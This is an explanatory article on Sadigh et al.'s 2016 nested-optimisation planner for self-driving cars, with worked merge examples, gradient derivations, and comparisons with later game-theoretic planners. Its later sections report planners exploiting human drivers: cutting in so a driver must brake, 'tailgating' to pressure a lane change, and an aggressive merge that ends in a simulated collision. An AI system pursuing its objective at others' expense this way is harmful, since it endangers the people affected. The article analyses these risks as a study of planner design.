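# Selfish robot planning around human drivers: the nested optimisation of Sadigh et al. (2016) and when it harms others

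## Why should a self-driving car plan for how other drivers react?

In research on self-driving cars, selfish robot planning means that the software predicts how a nearby human driver will react to each thing the car might do, then picks the action that turns out best for the car. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* to make self-driving cars less defensive. The label came two years later, when Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) compared their own planner with a "selfish baseline" of this kind in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*. "Selfish" describes what the software scores and doesn't imply that the car has a motive. A selfish planner gives no weight to how the human driver fares unless a designer adds that.

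Merging is the standard example. A self-driving car, here called the robot car, is in a lane that is about to end, and the lane beside it is full. The robot car must decide how far to cut in, and the person driving the nearest car in the next lane, here called the human driver, must decide how hard to brake. To choose well, each needs some idea of what the other will do.

### Predict, then avoid

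The older approach uses one piece of software to forecast where every other vehicle will be over the next few seconds, and another to find a path that stays clear of all the forecasts. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) calls this a "pipeline", in which the planner treats other cars as moving obstacles that its actions cannot affect. According to Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, treating people this way is the common assumption in the industry. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) mentions some planners that assume the other driver will hold the current speed, and others that use a learned model of human driving. But in a strict pipeline, the software makes its forecast before the robot car chooses what to do, so the forecast cannot depend on that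 choice.

Suppose the cars in the next lane all travel at 15 metres per second with 20 metres of clear road between them. The robot car is 5 metres long and its planner requires 10 metres of clearance at each end, so it needs a gap of 25 metres. The forecast may be accurate for undisturbed traffic, but it never contains a gap that long, so the robot car waits until its lane runs out. If one driver in the next lane drove 1 metre per second slower for five seconds, the gap ahead would grow by the missing 5 metres.

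Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. The name comes from work on robots that move through crowds of pedestrians, and *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the fullest early account. Several groups had tried to solve the problem by making their forecasts more precise. The region where a pedestrian might be grows as a forecast reaches further ahead, and with enough pedestrians these regions cover the whole floor. Trautman argued that better forecasts could not be enough, because even a planner that had every person's exact future path would freeze, or send the robot on a long detour, whenever those paths closed off the way through. For example, people walking shoulder to shoulder would part to let someone pass, but a planner that treats their paths as settled cannot represent that.

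Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. A state-of-the-art planner that did not model people and the robot making room for each other behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that did. That cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely, in crowds approaching one person per square metre. In one run, a robot that did not anticipate any interaction swung so wide to avoid the diners that it hit a wall. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, write that crowd researchers first adopted interaction models in 2012 and that these models were commonplace by 2017.

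The same reasoning applies to roads, since it needs only that people react, but the figures do not carry over, because diners move at walking pace and can step sideways, which a driver in dense traffic cannot. For cars, the early evidence is mostly anecdote. Techdirt's *Self-Driving Cars Have Twice The Accidents* (2015) quotes a press account of a self-driving Cadillac that had 150 yards to merge onto Interstate 395 and cross three lanes of traffic. Its cameras and lasers detected the vehicles around it, but the software had no basis for predicting that drivers would make room, and the person minding the car had to take over. In dense traffic, a car that waits for an opening may wait indefinitely and frustrate everyone behind it, according to *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019).

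The other common example is the four-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign and drivers sort out the order among themselves. In the New York Times, Richtel and Dougherty (2015), in *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem*, described a Google test car that could not get through one in 2009 because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward (quoted in The Week's *Google's driverless cars follow all traffic rules perfectly*). Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, attributes both getting stuck at four-way stops and never managing to merge to treating people as obstacles. The Google case fits that explanation only loosely, because the fault, as reported, sounds more like an over-strict rule about when to go than a prediction that the other drivers would leave no gap. In either case,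 a planner that expected the others to yield once the car moved would have got through.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the older approach is safe. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for Cars that Coordinate with People*, describe it as "physically safe" but defensive and opaque, meaning that other drivers cannot easily tell what the car is about to do. Fisac and colleagues say it can be unsafe in some cases as well as too cautious. For robots among pedestrians, at least, the dining-hall results support Fisac and colleagues.

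### Planning for a reaction

The 2016 paper starts from the fact that what a robot car does influences what the human driver does next, the kind of influence drivers rely on all the time. A car that edges over the lane marking gives the driver behind it a reason to slow down, whether or not anyone designed it to. The planner should therefore predict how the human driver would respond to each movement it considers, and judge the movement by the combined result of both cars' actions.

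When Sadigh and colleagues ran such a planner, the robot car merged in front of a human driver to make the driver slow down. It straddled two lanes to get a driver to move into a third. At a junction it backed up slightly, which led the other driver to go first. The researchers had not programmed any of these manoeuvres as signals. The planner calculated them when the human driver's reaction could improve its score.

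A *plan* is a sequence of steering and acceleration commands over the next few steps, written u_R for the robot car and u_H for the human driver. A *reward* is a number that scores how good a course of events is for one of them, written R_R or R_H. Some researchers use costs instead, which are negative rewards. Each reward depends on both plans, because either driver can cause a collision or block a lane.

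A *best response* is the plan that gives one party the highest reward when the other's plan is fixed. If the robot car is already halfway across the line, the human driver's best response is presumably to brake.

To predict that response, the planner needs an estimate of the human driver's reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates it from recordings of a person's driving. It looks for the weights on features such as speed, lane position and distance from other cars that make the recorded driving most probable.

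The planner also uses *receding-horizon planning*, also called model predictive control, in which it plans a few steps ahead, executes the first step, observes what happened and plans again. It can then correct a wrong prediction about the human driver at the next step, if there is still room to do so.

Together these pieces make a *nested optimisation*, in which an outer search runs over the robot car's plans and, for each candidate plan, an inner search finds the human driver's best response. This is a *leader-follower game*, or Stackelberg game, in which the robot car commits first and the human driver responds. Fisac and colleagues observe that this reverses the older pipeline, because the human driver is now expected to adapt entirely to the robot car's path, where previously the robot car adapted entirely to the human driver's predicted path.

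### Why not solve the whole game?

The human driver and the robot car influence each other. The human can speed up to close the gap and discourage the robot car from trying to enter it, which works because the robot car reacts to the human. A full model would have two players, each with a reward the other doesn't know, and each taking the other's choices into account. In the doctoral thesis *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, which sets out the 2016 method at length, Sadigh (2017) calls this the natural way to describe the interaction but abandons it for three reasons, which Dragan also gives.

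One problem is the amount of computation required. Sadigh described it as prohibitive even when the players have a limited set of separate positions and moves, and knew of no method for continuous ones, such as steering and acceleration. Fisac and colleagues assume that each party can see the whole situation, but still find that the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe the cars. Their two-car highway needs eight, and dividing each into only twenty levels would give 25.6 billion situations to evaluate.

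Even if the planner could compute a solution, it still would not know what to expect, because there may be many. The usual solution to such a game is a *simultaneous-play equilibrium*, also called a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of plans that are best responses to each other. In the merge, the robot car cutting in while the human driver brakes can be one equilibrium, and the robot car hanging back while the human driver keeps going can be another. The planner cannot work out from the mathematics which one this particular driver has in mind. If it guesses wrong, both cars go or both wait.

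Sadigh thinks people do not solve games in everyday tasks, and Dragan adds that the full game would be a poor model of day-to-day decisions even if the other two difficulties went away. A driver who sees a car drifting over the line probably just reacts to it. On this view, the best-response model, though a shortcut, may be closer to what drivers do than the full solution would be.

That last argument is the strongest, because it would still hold with faster computers, but other researchers dispute it. Fisac and colleagues (Sadigh and Dragan among them) later solved a simplified version of the two-way game, using coarse half-second steps over a five-second horizon and computing most of the solution in advance. They argue that it is reasonable to think of drivers as reasoning about one another over the next few seconds, though not as working through the detailed physics. Both descriptions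 probably fit some drivers some of the time. A driver reacting to a sudden cut-in within half a second has little time for strategy, while one squeezing slowly towards a lane closure has plenty. The leader-follower version is still in use. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents it in much the same form as in 2016, with the caveat that the nested searches are themselves computationally demanding.

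### Teammates and other drivers

Before the best-response model, Dragan's group had tried a simpler approach that treated the person as a teammate. It assumes that the robot and the person have the same reward and both know it, so the planner no longer has to solve a game. The planner can search for the best pair of plans as though it controlled both the robot and the person, carry out the robot's half and expect the person to carry out the other.

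People do not follow the joint plan, but the model is useful if the robot keeps replanning. Dragan reports an online study in which 234 participants worked with a robot avatar on route-finding puzzles, where the pair had to visit a set of targets between them as quickly as possible. When the robot stuck to its original plan, the person had to work around it. The pair finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the best joint plan after every target the person reached, and participants preferred that robot, especially at the beginning.

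This assumption suits a puzzle with a common score better than it suits driving. As Dragan acknowledges, the robot car shares its passenger's objective, but other drivers are trying to reach their own destinations, and these objectives sometimes compete. A planner that applied the teammate model to the merge, treating the robot car's reward as the common one, would expect the human driver to brake as hard as suited the robot car. Replanning easily corrects such a mistake in a puzzle, but at 15 metres per second the correction may come too late.

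The 2016 model drops the assumption of goodwill and gives the human driver a separate reward, so the driver makes room only when that is the driver's own best option. This is more realistic about strangers, though perhaps too bleak. Bansal and colleagues note that it is not uncommon for people to slow down and let others into their lane, which a reward based only on the driver's own progress and safety would miss. To get a gap, the robot car's planner looks for movements that make braking the human driver's best option.

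Such a planner can go wrong by expecting too much accommodation. After one of its cars collided with a bus in February 2016, Google explained that its test driver had believed the bus would slow or stop to let the car in, a statement that Hackaday's *The Predictability Problem with Self Driving Cars* (2016) quotes. The bus driver had not expected the car to pull out. Trautman and Patel describe a related trap in testing. One of their own crowd planners had no collisions among simulated pedestrians but was unsafe in 17% of runs when they tried it on recordings of real ones, and they blame simulated people who give way too readily. (A recording cannot step aside at all, so that test probably errs in the other direction.)

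A car that correctly predicts how much other drivers will accommodate it can also exploit them. Planners had always scored plans mainly on their own car's safety and progress, and Sun and colleagues note that this did little harm while the cars stayed out of everyone's way. Once the software can predict who will brake, the same scoring can favour cutting people off. Fisac and colleagues insist that reasoning about how other drivers will react does not in itself make a car more aggressive, because its behaviour depends on the objective its designer chooses, which can include the comfort and safety of others. When does a car exploit other drivers, and what would a designer have to change to prevent it?

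## How does the robot choose its plan?

The planner needs two rewards, a prediction of how the human driver will respond, and a search. A merge described by just two numbers can illustrate all of these.

### A merge in two numbers

Let a be how far the robot car cuts into the next lane, and b how hard the human driver brakes. The units are arbitrary, so a = 2 means twice as far in as a = 1 and doesn't stand for any number of metres. Suppose the rewards are:

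R_H = −b² − (a − b)²

R_R = a − (a − b)²

The term −b² is what braking costs the human driver in comfort and lost time. The term −(a − b)² is the danger that remains when the braking does not match the cut-in, and it costs both parties the same. The a at the front of R_R is the robot car's progress into the lane. R_R leaves out −b², so the planner is selfish in the sense used here. (The danger term also penalises braking harder than the cut-in calls for, which is odd, but the human driver never does that in the cases below.)

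For any given a, the human driver's reward R_H is highest where its slope in b is zero, which means −2b + 2(a − b) = 0, or b = a/2. The driver brakes only enough to remove half of the mismatch, because braking also lowers R_H.

The planner substitutes this response into the robot car's reward, which becomes a − (a/2)², or a − a²/4. This is highest at a = 2, so the robot car cuts in by that amount and predicts b = 1, with R_R = 1 and R_H = −2. If it had stayed in its lane, both rewards would have been zero.

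A planner of the older kind that predicts the human driver will not brake would maximise a − a² and stop at a = 1/2. The car and its reward are the same in both cases, so the difference in prediction alone takes the robot car four times as far into the lane.

The full method does the same thing with longer lists of numbers. It needs a model of how cars move, an estimate of R_H from real driving, and a way to search for a plan without solving the problem by hand.

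### How the cars move and what the driver is after

In the doctoral thesis, Sadigh describes each car by four numbers: its coordinates x and y, its heading ψ, and its speed v. A driver, human or software, has two commands, steering (u₁) and acceleration (u₂). The four numbers then change at these rates:

- x changes at v·cos ψ and y at v·sin ψ, so the car goes where it points.
- ψ changes at v·u₁, so the same steering command turns a faster car more quickly, and a stationary car cannot turn.
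- v changes at u₂ − μv, where μ is a friction coefficient, so a car with no acceleration command gradually slows down.

This car model is very simple and leaves out tyre grip and weight. The later planner by Fisac and colleagues used a more detailed "bicycle" model, which treats each axle as a single wheel.

The software predicts both cars' motion in short time steps. The current state and the two drivers' commands determine the next state with no randomness, which Sadigh et al. consider reasonable for short interactions. The method also assumes that the planner has both cars' exact positions and speeds. It models only one human driver this way and can treat any other traffic as an outside disturbance.

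At each step the human driver collects a reward r_H = w · φ. Here φ is a list of features, which are measurements of the situation, and w is a list of weights that set how much each one counts. Sadigh uses five features:

- **Road edge:** a bell-shaped function of the distance d to the edge, proportional to exp(−c·d²), which is close to zero in mid-road and climbs steeply near the edge.
- **Lane:** the same kind of function, centred on the middle of the lane.
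- **Speed:** (v − v_max)², where v_max is the speed limit. A driver who likes to travel at the limit has a negative weight here.
- **Heading:** how closely the car's direction lines up with the road.
- **Collision:** a bell-shaped hump around the robot car, stretched along its heading, so that a given distance directly behind it counts as more dangerous than the same distance to its side.

Adding up r_H over the next N steps gives R_H.

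The robot car's movements appear in only one of these features, the collision hump, so the planner can influence the predicted human driver only by moving that hump. The predicted driver brakes for a merging car because being close to it lowers the driver's reward. The model does not include politeness, irritation or right of way. How far the predicted driver gives way depends on the size of the collision weight relative to the other weights.

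The robot car's reward R_R is a weighted sum of the same kind, with weights that the designer picks. In some experiments Sadigh added a term about the human driver, such as a penalty on the square of that driver's speed, to make the robot car look for ways of slowing the person down. (The test with real drivers comes later.)

### Learning the weights from a person's driving

Nobody can read the weights w off a driver directly, so Sadigh estimated them in advance. A single person drove in a simulator among several autonomous cars, which followed routes computed beforehand. Inverse reinforcement learning then recovered the weights from the recording, using the rule

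P(u_H | x, w) = exp(R_H(x, u_R, u_H)) / ∫ exp(R_H(x, u_R, ũ)) dũ

where x is the starting state of both cars and the integral runs over every plan ũ that the driver could have chosen. Under this rule, a plan that scores one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely. The driver usually does something close to the best plan but may miss it, and misses are more common when they cost little. Researchers call this the maximum-entropy model.

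The numerator is easy to compute. The integral is not, because the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the situation. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoided it by looking only at the neighbourhood of the recorded plan. They replaced the reward there with a quadratic approximation, for which the integral has a known solution:

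log P ≈ ½ gᵀM⁻¹g + ½ log|−M| − (d/2) log 2π

Here g is the slope of the total reward at the recorded plan, M is the matrix of its second derivatives, and d is the number of commands in the plan. The g term is zero if the plan is exactly at a peak of the reward and negative otherwise. The log|−M| term is larger when the peak is sharper. Weights therefore score higher in the search when they place the person's recorded plan near a sharp peak of the reward.

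This requires only that small changes would have made the recorded driving worse. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route overall. Earlier methods mostly assumed that the whole demonstration was the best possible or close to it, which is hard for anyone to achieve in a driving simulator.

For some weights, the recorded plan lies in a valley of the reward, where the formula is undefined, and a search can easily start from such weights. Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that turns the valley into a peak, then force that feature's weight to zero as the search continues.

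In the merging example, the planner can estimate the human driver's weights from braking data. With unknown weights, the driver's reward is R_H = −w₁b² − w₂(a − b)². The probability rule then makes b follow a normal distribution with average a·w₂/(w₁ + w₂) and variance 1/(2(w₁ + w₂)). The driver's average braking determines the ratio of the weights, and the scatter around that average determines their size. A driver who brakes at half the cut-in on average, with a standard deviation of 1/2, has w₁ = w₂ = 1, the reward used above.

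Using the wrong weights can lower the robot car's own reward. Suppose it meets a driver who minds braking three times as much, so that w₁ = 3. This driver's best response is b = a/4. A planner with the right weights would choose a = 8/9. A planner that still used w₁ = 1 would choose a = 2 and predict b = 1, but the driver would brake by only 1/2. The robot car's reward would then be 2 − (1.5)² = −0.25, which is worse than if it had never tried to merge.

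Sadigh acknowledges that the method relies heavily on treating all humans as having one constant set of weights. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, relaxed this assumption by giving the planner two driver models, one attentive and one distracted. They made the distracted model by manually lowering the learned weights on collision avoidance. The planner keeps a probability for each type, updates it as it observes the driver, and scores each robot plan by its average result across the two.

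The learning step also treats the human driver as noisy, while the basic planner uses only the most probable response. This doesn't matter in the merging example, because scatter in b lowers the robot car's expected reward by 1/4 whatever a is, so a = 2 remains the best choice. It would matter for a reward that drops sharply near a collision, where braking slightly too little lowers the reward much more than braking slightly too much raises it. Sadigh lists planning with a probabilistic driver model among the important next steps.

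### One search inside another

With R_H estimated, the planner faces two linked problems. The inner one predicts the human driver:

u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

The outer one chooses for the robot car:

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

"Argmax" means the plan that gives the highest value, and the star marks a best plan. In the merging example, the inner problem gave b = a/2 and the outer one gave a = 2. The inner problem assumes the human driver knows the robot car's true plan, which Sadigh et al. justify on the grounds that the horizon is short.

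Roboticists call a system like this *underactuated* because the planner directly controls only part of it. The planner steers the robot car and can affect the human-driven car only through the driver's response.

Trying every robot plan is impractical, even for short plans. With five time steps, two commands per step and ten possible values per command, there are ten billion plans, and each would need its own inner search.

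Sadigh et al. instead use a gradient method. The planner starts from a candidate plan, calculates which small adjustment would raise R_R fastest, makes it, and repeats. This works with continuous steering and acceleration, but for each adjustment the planner needs the slope of R_R, including the part that comes from the human driver changing course in response.

### The gradient

A small change in the robot car's plan affects R_R directly, and it also affects R_R by changing what the human driver does. The chain rule adds up the two effects:

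dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

Two of these derivatives, ∂R_R/∂u_R and ∂R_R/∂u_H, are easy to compute. The planner has a formula for R_R in terms of both plans, so it can use back-propagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the calculation.

The difficult term is ∂u_H*/∂u_R, the rate at which the human driver's best plan changes as the robot car's plan changes. u_H* is the output of a search, so it has no formula to differentiate. Estimating the derivative by nudging each robot command in turn would be slow, because the inner search would have to be rerun every time.

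The way round this is *implicit differentiation*. At the human driver's best plan, the slope of R_H with respect to that driver's own commands must be zero, since otherwise a small change would improve it:

∂R_H/∂u_H (x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)) = 0

This holds for every robot plan, because the predicted driver finds a new best response each time. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero as u_R varies, and its derivative with respect to u_R is zero as well. Now u_R enters that expression directly and also through u_H*, so the derivative has two parts:

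(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)(∂u_H*/∂u_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

Rearranging gives the missing piece:

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The mixed derivative, ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R, measures how much a change in the robot car's plan changes the slope of the human driver's reward at the old peak. The inverse matrix converts that change in slope into how far the driver's plan must shift to reach the new peak. If the peak is sharp, because the driver has strong reasons to keep to one plan, the plan shifts only a little. The planner runs the inner search once for each candidate plan and does the rest with linear algebra. With five time steps, each plan has ten numbers, so the matrices are ten-by-ten.

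(The order of the two factors matters for matrices. Sadigh and colleagues print them the other way round in the paper on information gathering, which is correct only if rows and columns are swapped throughout.)

The formula holds in the merging example. The slope of R_H in b is 2a − 4b. Differentiating this slope with respect to b gives −4, and differentiating it with respect to a gives 2. The formula then gives −(1/−4) × 2 = 1/2, which is the slope of b = a/2.

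In the example, the extra term makes the robot car cut in further. Suppose the search has reached a = 1, where the human driver brakes by b = 1/2. The direct effect of cutting in further is 1 − 2(a − b) = 0, so a planner that ignored the driver's response would stop there. The extra term, which is the effect through the driver's response, is 2(a − b) × 1/2 = 1/2. The total slope is therefore still positive, and the search continues to a = 2. The robot car cuts in by the second unit only because the planner predicts that the human driver will brake harder as the car cuts in further.

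Fisac and colleagues left this term out of the short-range part of their own planner. They found that including it took substantially more computation. In some simulated scenarios it changed nothing, while in others it made the car drive more aggressively, which is consistent with the merging example.

### What the formula needs

The derivation requires the human driver's reward to be smooth. Sadigh et al. (2016) builds its features from smooth functions like bell curves and squares. A hard rule, such as a fixed penalty for touching a solid line, would violate this requirement.

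The matrix of second derivatives must also have an inverse. It has none when some change to the human driver's plan makes no difference, to second order, to that driver's reward. There may then be many equally good responses, and no definite rate at which the best response shifts. The driver may also have two separate good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A small movement by the robot car can change which option is better, making the best response jump from one side to the other. The gradient does not capture this jump, because it describes only small shifts around the current response.

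The condition most likely to fail on a real road is that no constraint is active, because a car can brake only so hard. Suppose the human driver in the merging example cannot brake harder than b = 0.8. Nothing changes up to a = 1.6, but beyond that the driver is braking at the limit and does not respond to further cutting in. The true slope is then zero, while the formula still gives 1/2. A planner that took the limit into account would stop at a = 1.6, for a reward of 0.96. A planner that ignored it would go to a = 2 as before and get a reward of 0.56 instead of the predicted 1.

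Sadigh and colleagues built such limits into the reward as penalties for excessive commands and for leaving the road. This keeps the problem unconstrained and the formula valid. But other features of the reward can outweigh a penalty, so the planner might predict slightly harder braking than the car can deliver.

More recent software can enforce the limits directly. *Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) presents a solver that differentiates through optimal plans with general constraints on both the state and the commands. In the paper's comparison, the solver ran more than three times as fast as other leading solvers on an ordinary processor. The learning step can also use the same kind of derivative. *A Gauss-Newton-Induced Structure-Exploiting Algorithm for Differentiable Optimal Control* (2025) starts a controller in the same situation as a recorded human driver, measures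 the squared distance between the two trajectories, and adjusts the controller's parameters to reduce it. The method is meant to make an automated car drive more like a person, but a designer could presumably fit a model of other drivers in a similar way.

### A local optimum

Sadigh passes the gradient to L-BFGS, a standard quasi-Newton solver. It uses the gradients from its recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing, so it chooses better steps than a method that only follows the slope uphill. L-BFGS converges quickly. Sadigh notes that other solvers would also work.

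L-BFGS stops when no small change improves the plan. The merging example has only one such plan, so the solver would find the best answer there, but a real road usually has several. Staying behind another car may be one and overtaking it another, with worse plans in between, and the solver tends to stop at whichever is nearer to its starting plan. The robot car may therefore hang back even when an excellent merge is available.

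The inner problem has the same weakness. u_H* is defined as the best of all the human driver's plans, but the derivation uses only the condition that the slope is zero, which holds at every peak. If the inner search settles on braking when the actual driver's best option is to change lanes, the gradient accurately describes how the braking would shift with the robot's plan, rather than how the lane change would.

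### Carrying out the first step

Once the solver stops, the robot car executes only the first command of u_R*, and the planner solves the nested problem again from the cars' new positions. Replanning corrects the predicted position but not the weights in the driver model, so the planner may repeat the same prediction error at each step unless it also updates that model.

Planners use short horizons partly to limit computing time and partly because sensors have limited range. Sadigh and colleagues write the horizon simply as N steps. They describe the optimisation's speed as "close to real-time" but say that it still needed to be more efficient.

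Fisac and colleagues built a similar planner that looked half a second ahead, in five steps of a tenth of a second each. At their nominal highway speed of 30 metres per second, a car covers 15 metres in that time. They put a typical lane change at about 1.5 seconds, three times as long as the plan. When they extended the horizon to 2 seconds and started the solver from several different trajectories, to make it less likely to get stuck at a poor local optimum, it could no longer run in real time. Horizons beyond 2 seconds were intractable.

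A planner that looks only half a second ahead cannot compare a completed merge with staying in its lane. It moves over only if the first part of the movement raises its score. In Fisac and colleagues' simulations, the short-range planner, running without the response term, merged slowly when it started ahead of the human driver. When it started behind the human driver in the neighbouring lane, it overtook but never moved across. When it started behind the human driver in the same lane, it accelerated, then braked and stayed where it was. It completed all three manoeuvres after Fisac and colleagues added an estimate of how the next five seconds would turn out to the score at the end of each short plan.

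Sadigh likewise says that a planner for real roads would need a longer horizon. A longer horizon may not be enough, though. Fisac and colleagues' 2-second version still failed to overtake, with or without the response term and from every starting trajectory they tried. They blame its assumption that the human driver knows, seconds in advance, what the robot car will do.

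## What does the planner assume about who moves first and what the human knows?

The nested optimisation needs an order of play as well as the two rewards. The planner assumes that the robot car chooses first, and that the human driver knows the chosen plan and treats it as unchangeable (the *fixed-plan assumption*). Sadigh et al. adopted this order to avoid solving the full two-way game, and expected it to be good enough for everyday driving. The order of play can change the outcome of a merge even when both rewards stay the same.

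### The same merge in three orders

In the merging example, the robot car chose its cut-in a, then the human driver chose how hard to brake, b, giving a = 2 and b = 1. If they instead choose at the same moment, neither can see the other's choice first, so the natural prediction is a simultaneous-play equilibrium. The human driver's best response is still b = a/2. For a given b, the robot car's reward a − (a − b)² is highest where 1 − 2(a − b) = 0, or a = b + 1/2. Only a = 1 and b = 1/2 satisfy both equations.

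If the human driver goes first and knows that the robot car will respond with a = b + 1/2, the mismatch a − b is 1/2 however hard the driver brakes. Braking therefore removes none of the danger and only makes the trip slower and less comfortable. The driver does not brake at all, and the robot car responds with a = 1/2.

| Who chooses first | Cut-in a | Braking b | Robot car's reward | Human driver's reward |
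|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot car | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/2 |
| Human driver | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

The reward formulas are the same in every row, so the differences come only from who commits first. Compared with simultaneous play, going first raises the robot car's reward by 1/4 and lowers the human driver's by 3/2. When the human driver goes first, the robot car ends up where the older kind of planner put it. That planner predicted that the driver would not brake, which in effect let every other driver go first.

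A driver who visibly refuses to brake can make the robot car settle for a shallow cut-in. The driver in Sadigh's model never tries this, because the robot car's plan is fixed and trying to change it would gain the driver nothing. Sadigh concedes that the model would not work well in adversarial situations. But a driver who speeds up to close a gap is adversarial in a weak sense at most, and such drivers seem likely in a crowded merge.

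### What the human driver knows

Sadigh et al. first assume that the human driver watches what the robot car has done so far, extrapolates it over the next few steps, and chooses the best response to that extrapolation. For example, if a car has been drifting left, a driver can reasonably expect it to keep drifting left. Because the horizon is short, Sadigh et al. then set the extrapolation equal to the robot car's actual plan.

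With that substitution, the planner assumes the driver will react to a cut-in that has not yet begun. If the driver extrapolated from past movements alone, the planner could change the rest of its plan without changing what the driver expects. The predicted braking would stay the same, and the response term in the gradient, which took the robot car from a = 1 to a = 2, would be zero. The robot car could still influence the driver, but only through movements the driver had seen.

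Fisac and colleagues call the assumption hardly realistic except over very short horizons. In *Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games*, Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues relied on it for half a second at a time and warned that over longer horizons it may make the robot car overconfident. The error should be small over half a second, since a car cannot change course much in that time.

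This leaves the designer with a trade-off, because a planner with a longer horizon can account for more of a merge but must assume that the driver foresees more too. Fisac and colleagues' two-second planner went wrong in a test behind a simulated driver who held a steady 24 metres per second. The robot car braked abruptly to avoid a collision and stayed behind. At every step, the planner wrongly predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second.

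*TSC* (2026) drops the assumption that followers know what the leader will do. It trains many simulated cars to drive among one another by trial and error. Each car treats some of its neighbours as leaders, but it cannot observe what they are about to do, so it responds to a prediction of their actions. The paper describes the result as a "biased but tractable approximation" to the leader-follower game. Human drivers, like these simulated cars, have to guess what other cars will do.

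### A fixed plan that keeps changing

The fixed-plan assumption also conflicts with receding-horizon planning, because the predicted driver treats as settled a plan that the robot car will soon revise.

In the merging example, a = 2 is not the robot car's best response to b = 1. Once the driver has braked that hard, the robot car could raise its reward from 1 to 5/4 by pulling back to a = 3/2. It planned a = 2 only because the driver brakes harder when expecting a deeper cut-in.

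A driver who expected this would brake by only 3/4. The robot car would then prefer a = 5/4, and the driver would brake by 5/8. As this repeats, the cut-in goes from 2 to 3/2, 5/4 and 9/8, approaching the simultaneous-play result of 1. The advantage of going first lasts only while the driver believes that the robot car will not revise its plan.

Game theorists call a plan *time-inconsistent* if solving the problem again partway through gives a different plan, even though nothing unexpected has happened. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) works through a five-step example. The leader's original plan ended with the commands 0.19 and 0.12. The follower behaved exactly as predicted, but when the leader solved the problem again with two steps left, the last two commands became −1.06 and −0.3.

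In the same example, a leader with the wrong model of the follower had a total cost of 1,390.6, lower than the 1,493.9 of a leader with the right model. A leader who replans no longer follows the plan that was best at the start, so a modelling error can by chance lead to a better result. But when Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues ran 1,000 random versions of a collision-avoidance game, the correct model came closest to the lowest cost on average, and the wrong ones usually led to much higher costs.

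It is hard to say how much time-inconsistency matters on a real road. A car that is already halfway across the line is partly committed, because going back takes time and may be dangerous. A driver who has seen the car move only slightly towards the line has less reason to believe that it will cross.

One way to avoid the inconsistency is for each party to choose a rule for responding to the current situation instead of a fixed list of commands. Game theorists call this a *feedback* game. If the two parties solve it again partway through, they get the same rules as before.

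### Five seconds of feedback

The simplified five-second game that Fisac and colleagues solved is a feedback game. It is the upper level of a *hierarchical planner*, and their half-second planner is the lower level.

In the five-second game, the robot car still goes first, but only within each half-second step. The human driver sees the robot car's current action and responds, and both see the new situation before either chooses again. There is no five-second plan for the driver to know. The driver can influence what the robot car does later, for example by speeding up to make a merge less attractive.

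The software solves the game backwards. At the last step, it calculates how good each response would be for the human driver, for every situation and every action the robot car could take. As in the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a response is proportional to exp(Q_H), where Q_H is the total reward the driver can expect from that response onwards. The software averages the robot car's reward over these probabilities, then records the car's best action and its value. It then moves back one step and repeats the calculation, using the recorded values for later steps, until it has covered all ten steps.

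The calculation is feasible because the upper level uses only three quantities: the distance between the cars along the road, their difference in speed, and the robot car's sideways position. On Fisac and colleagues' grid, this gives 73,831 situations, compared with billions for the full description. This version assumes that the human driver stays in the left lane. A larger version also tracks the human driver's sideways position and has 226,800 situations.

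The result is a table V that gives the robot car's expected reward over the next five seconds from any situation. The lower level maximises

R_R = (reward over the next half-second) + V(situation at the end of it)

A plan can therefore win because it leaves the robot car well placed, even if its first half-second looks no better than the alternatives. The lower level only has to look V up, so it can still run in real time. (These tables cover only a straight two-lane highway, and other kinds of road would need their own.)

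When the robot car started behind the human driver in the same lane, the smaller table led it to move into the right lane, reach 39.94 metres per second, almost 5 above its target speed, and return to the left lane in front of the human driver. With the larger table, it first drove up close behind the other car to press the driver to change lanes, which Fisac and colleagues call "tailgating". If the driver stayed in the lane, the robot car went round.

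Those runs left out the gradient's response term. When Fisac and colleagues restored it, a merge that started from behind the human driver ended in a collision, because the robot car tried to merge before it had passed the driver. This happened with both tables. They conclude that treating the human as a pure follower may lead to "undesirably aggressive" driving, because the robot car's planner assumes the driver will make way in advance.

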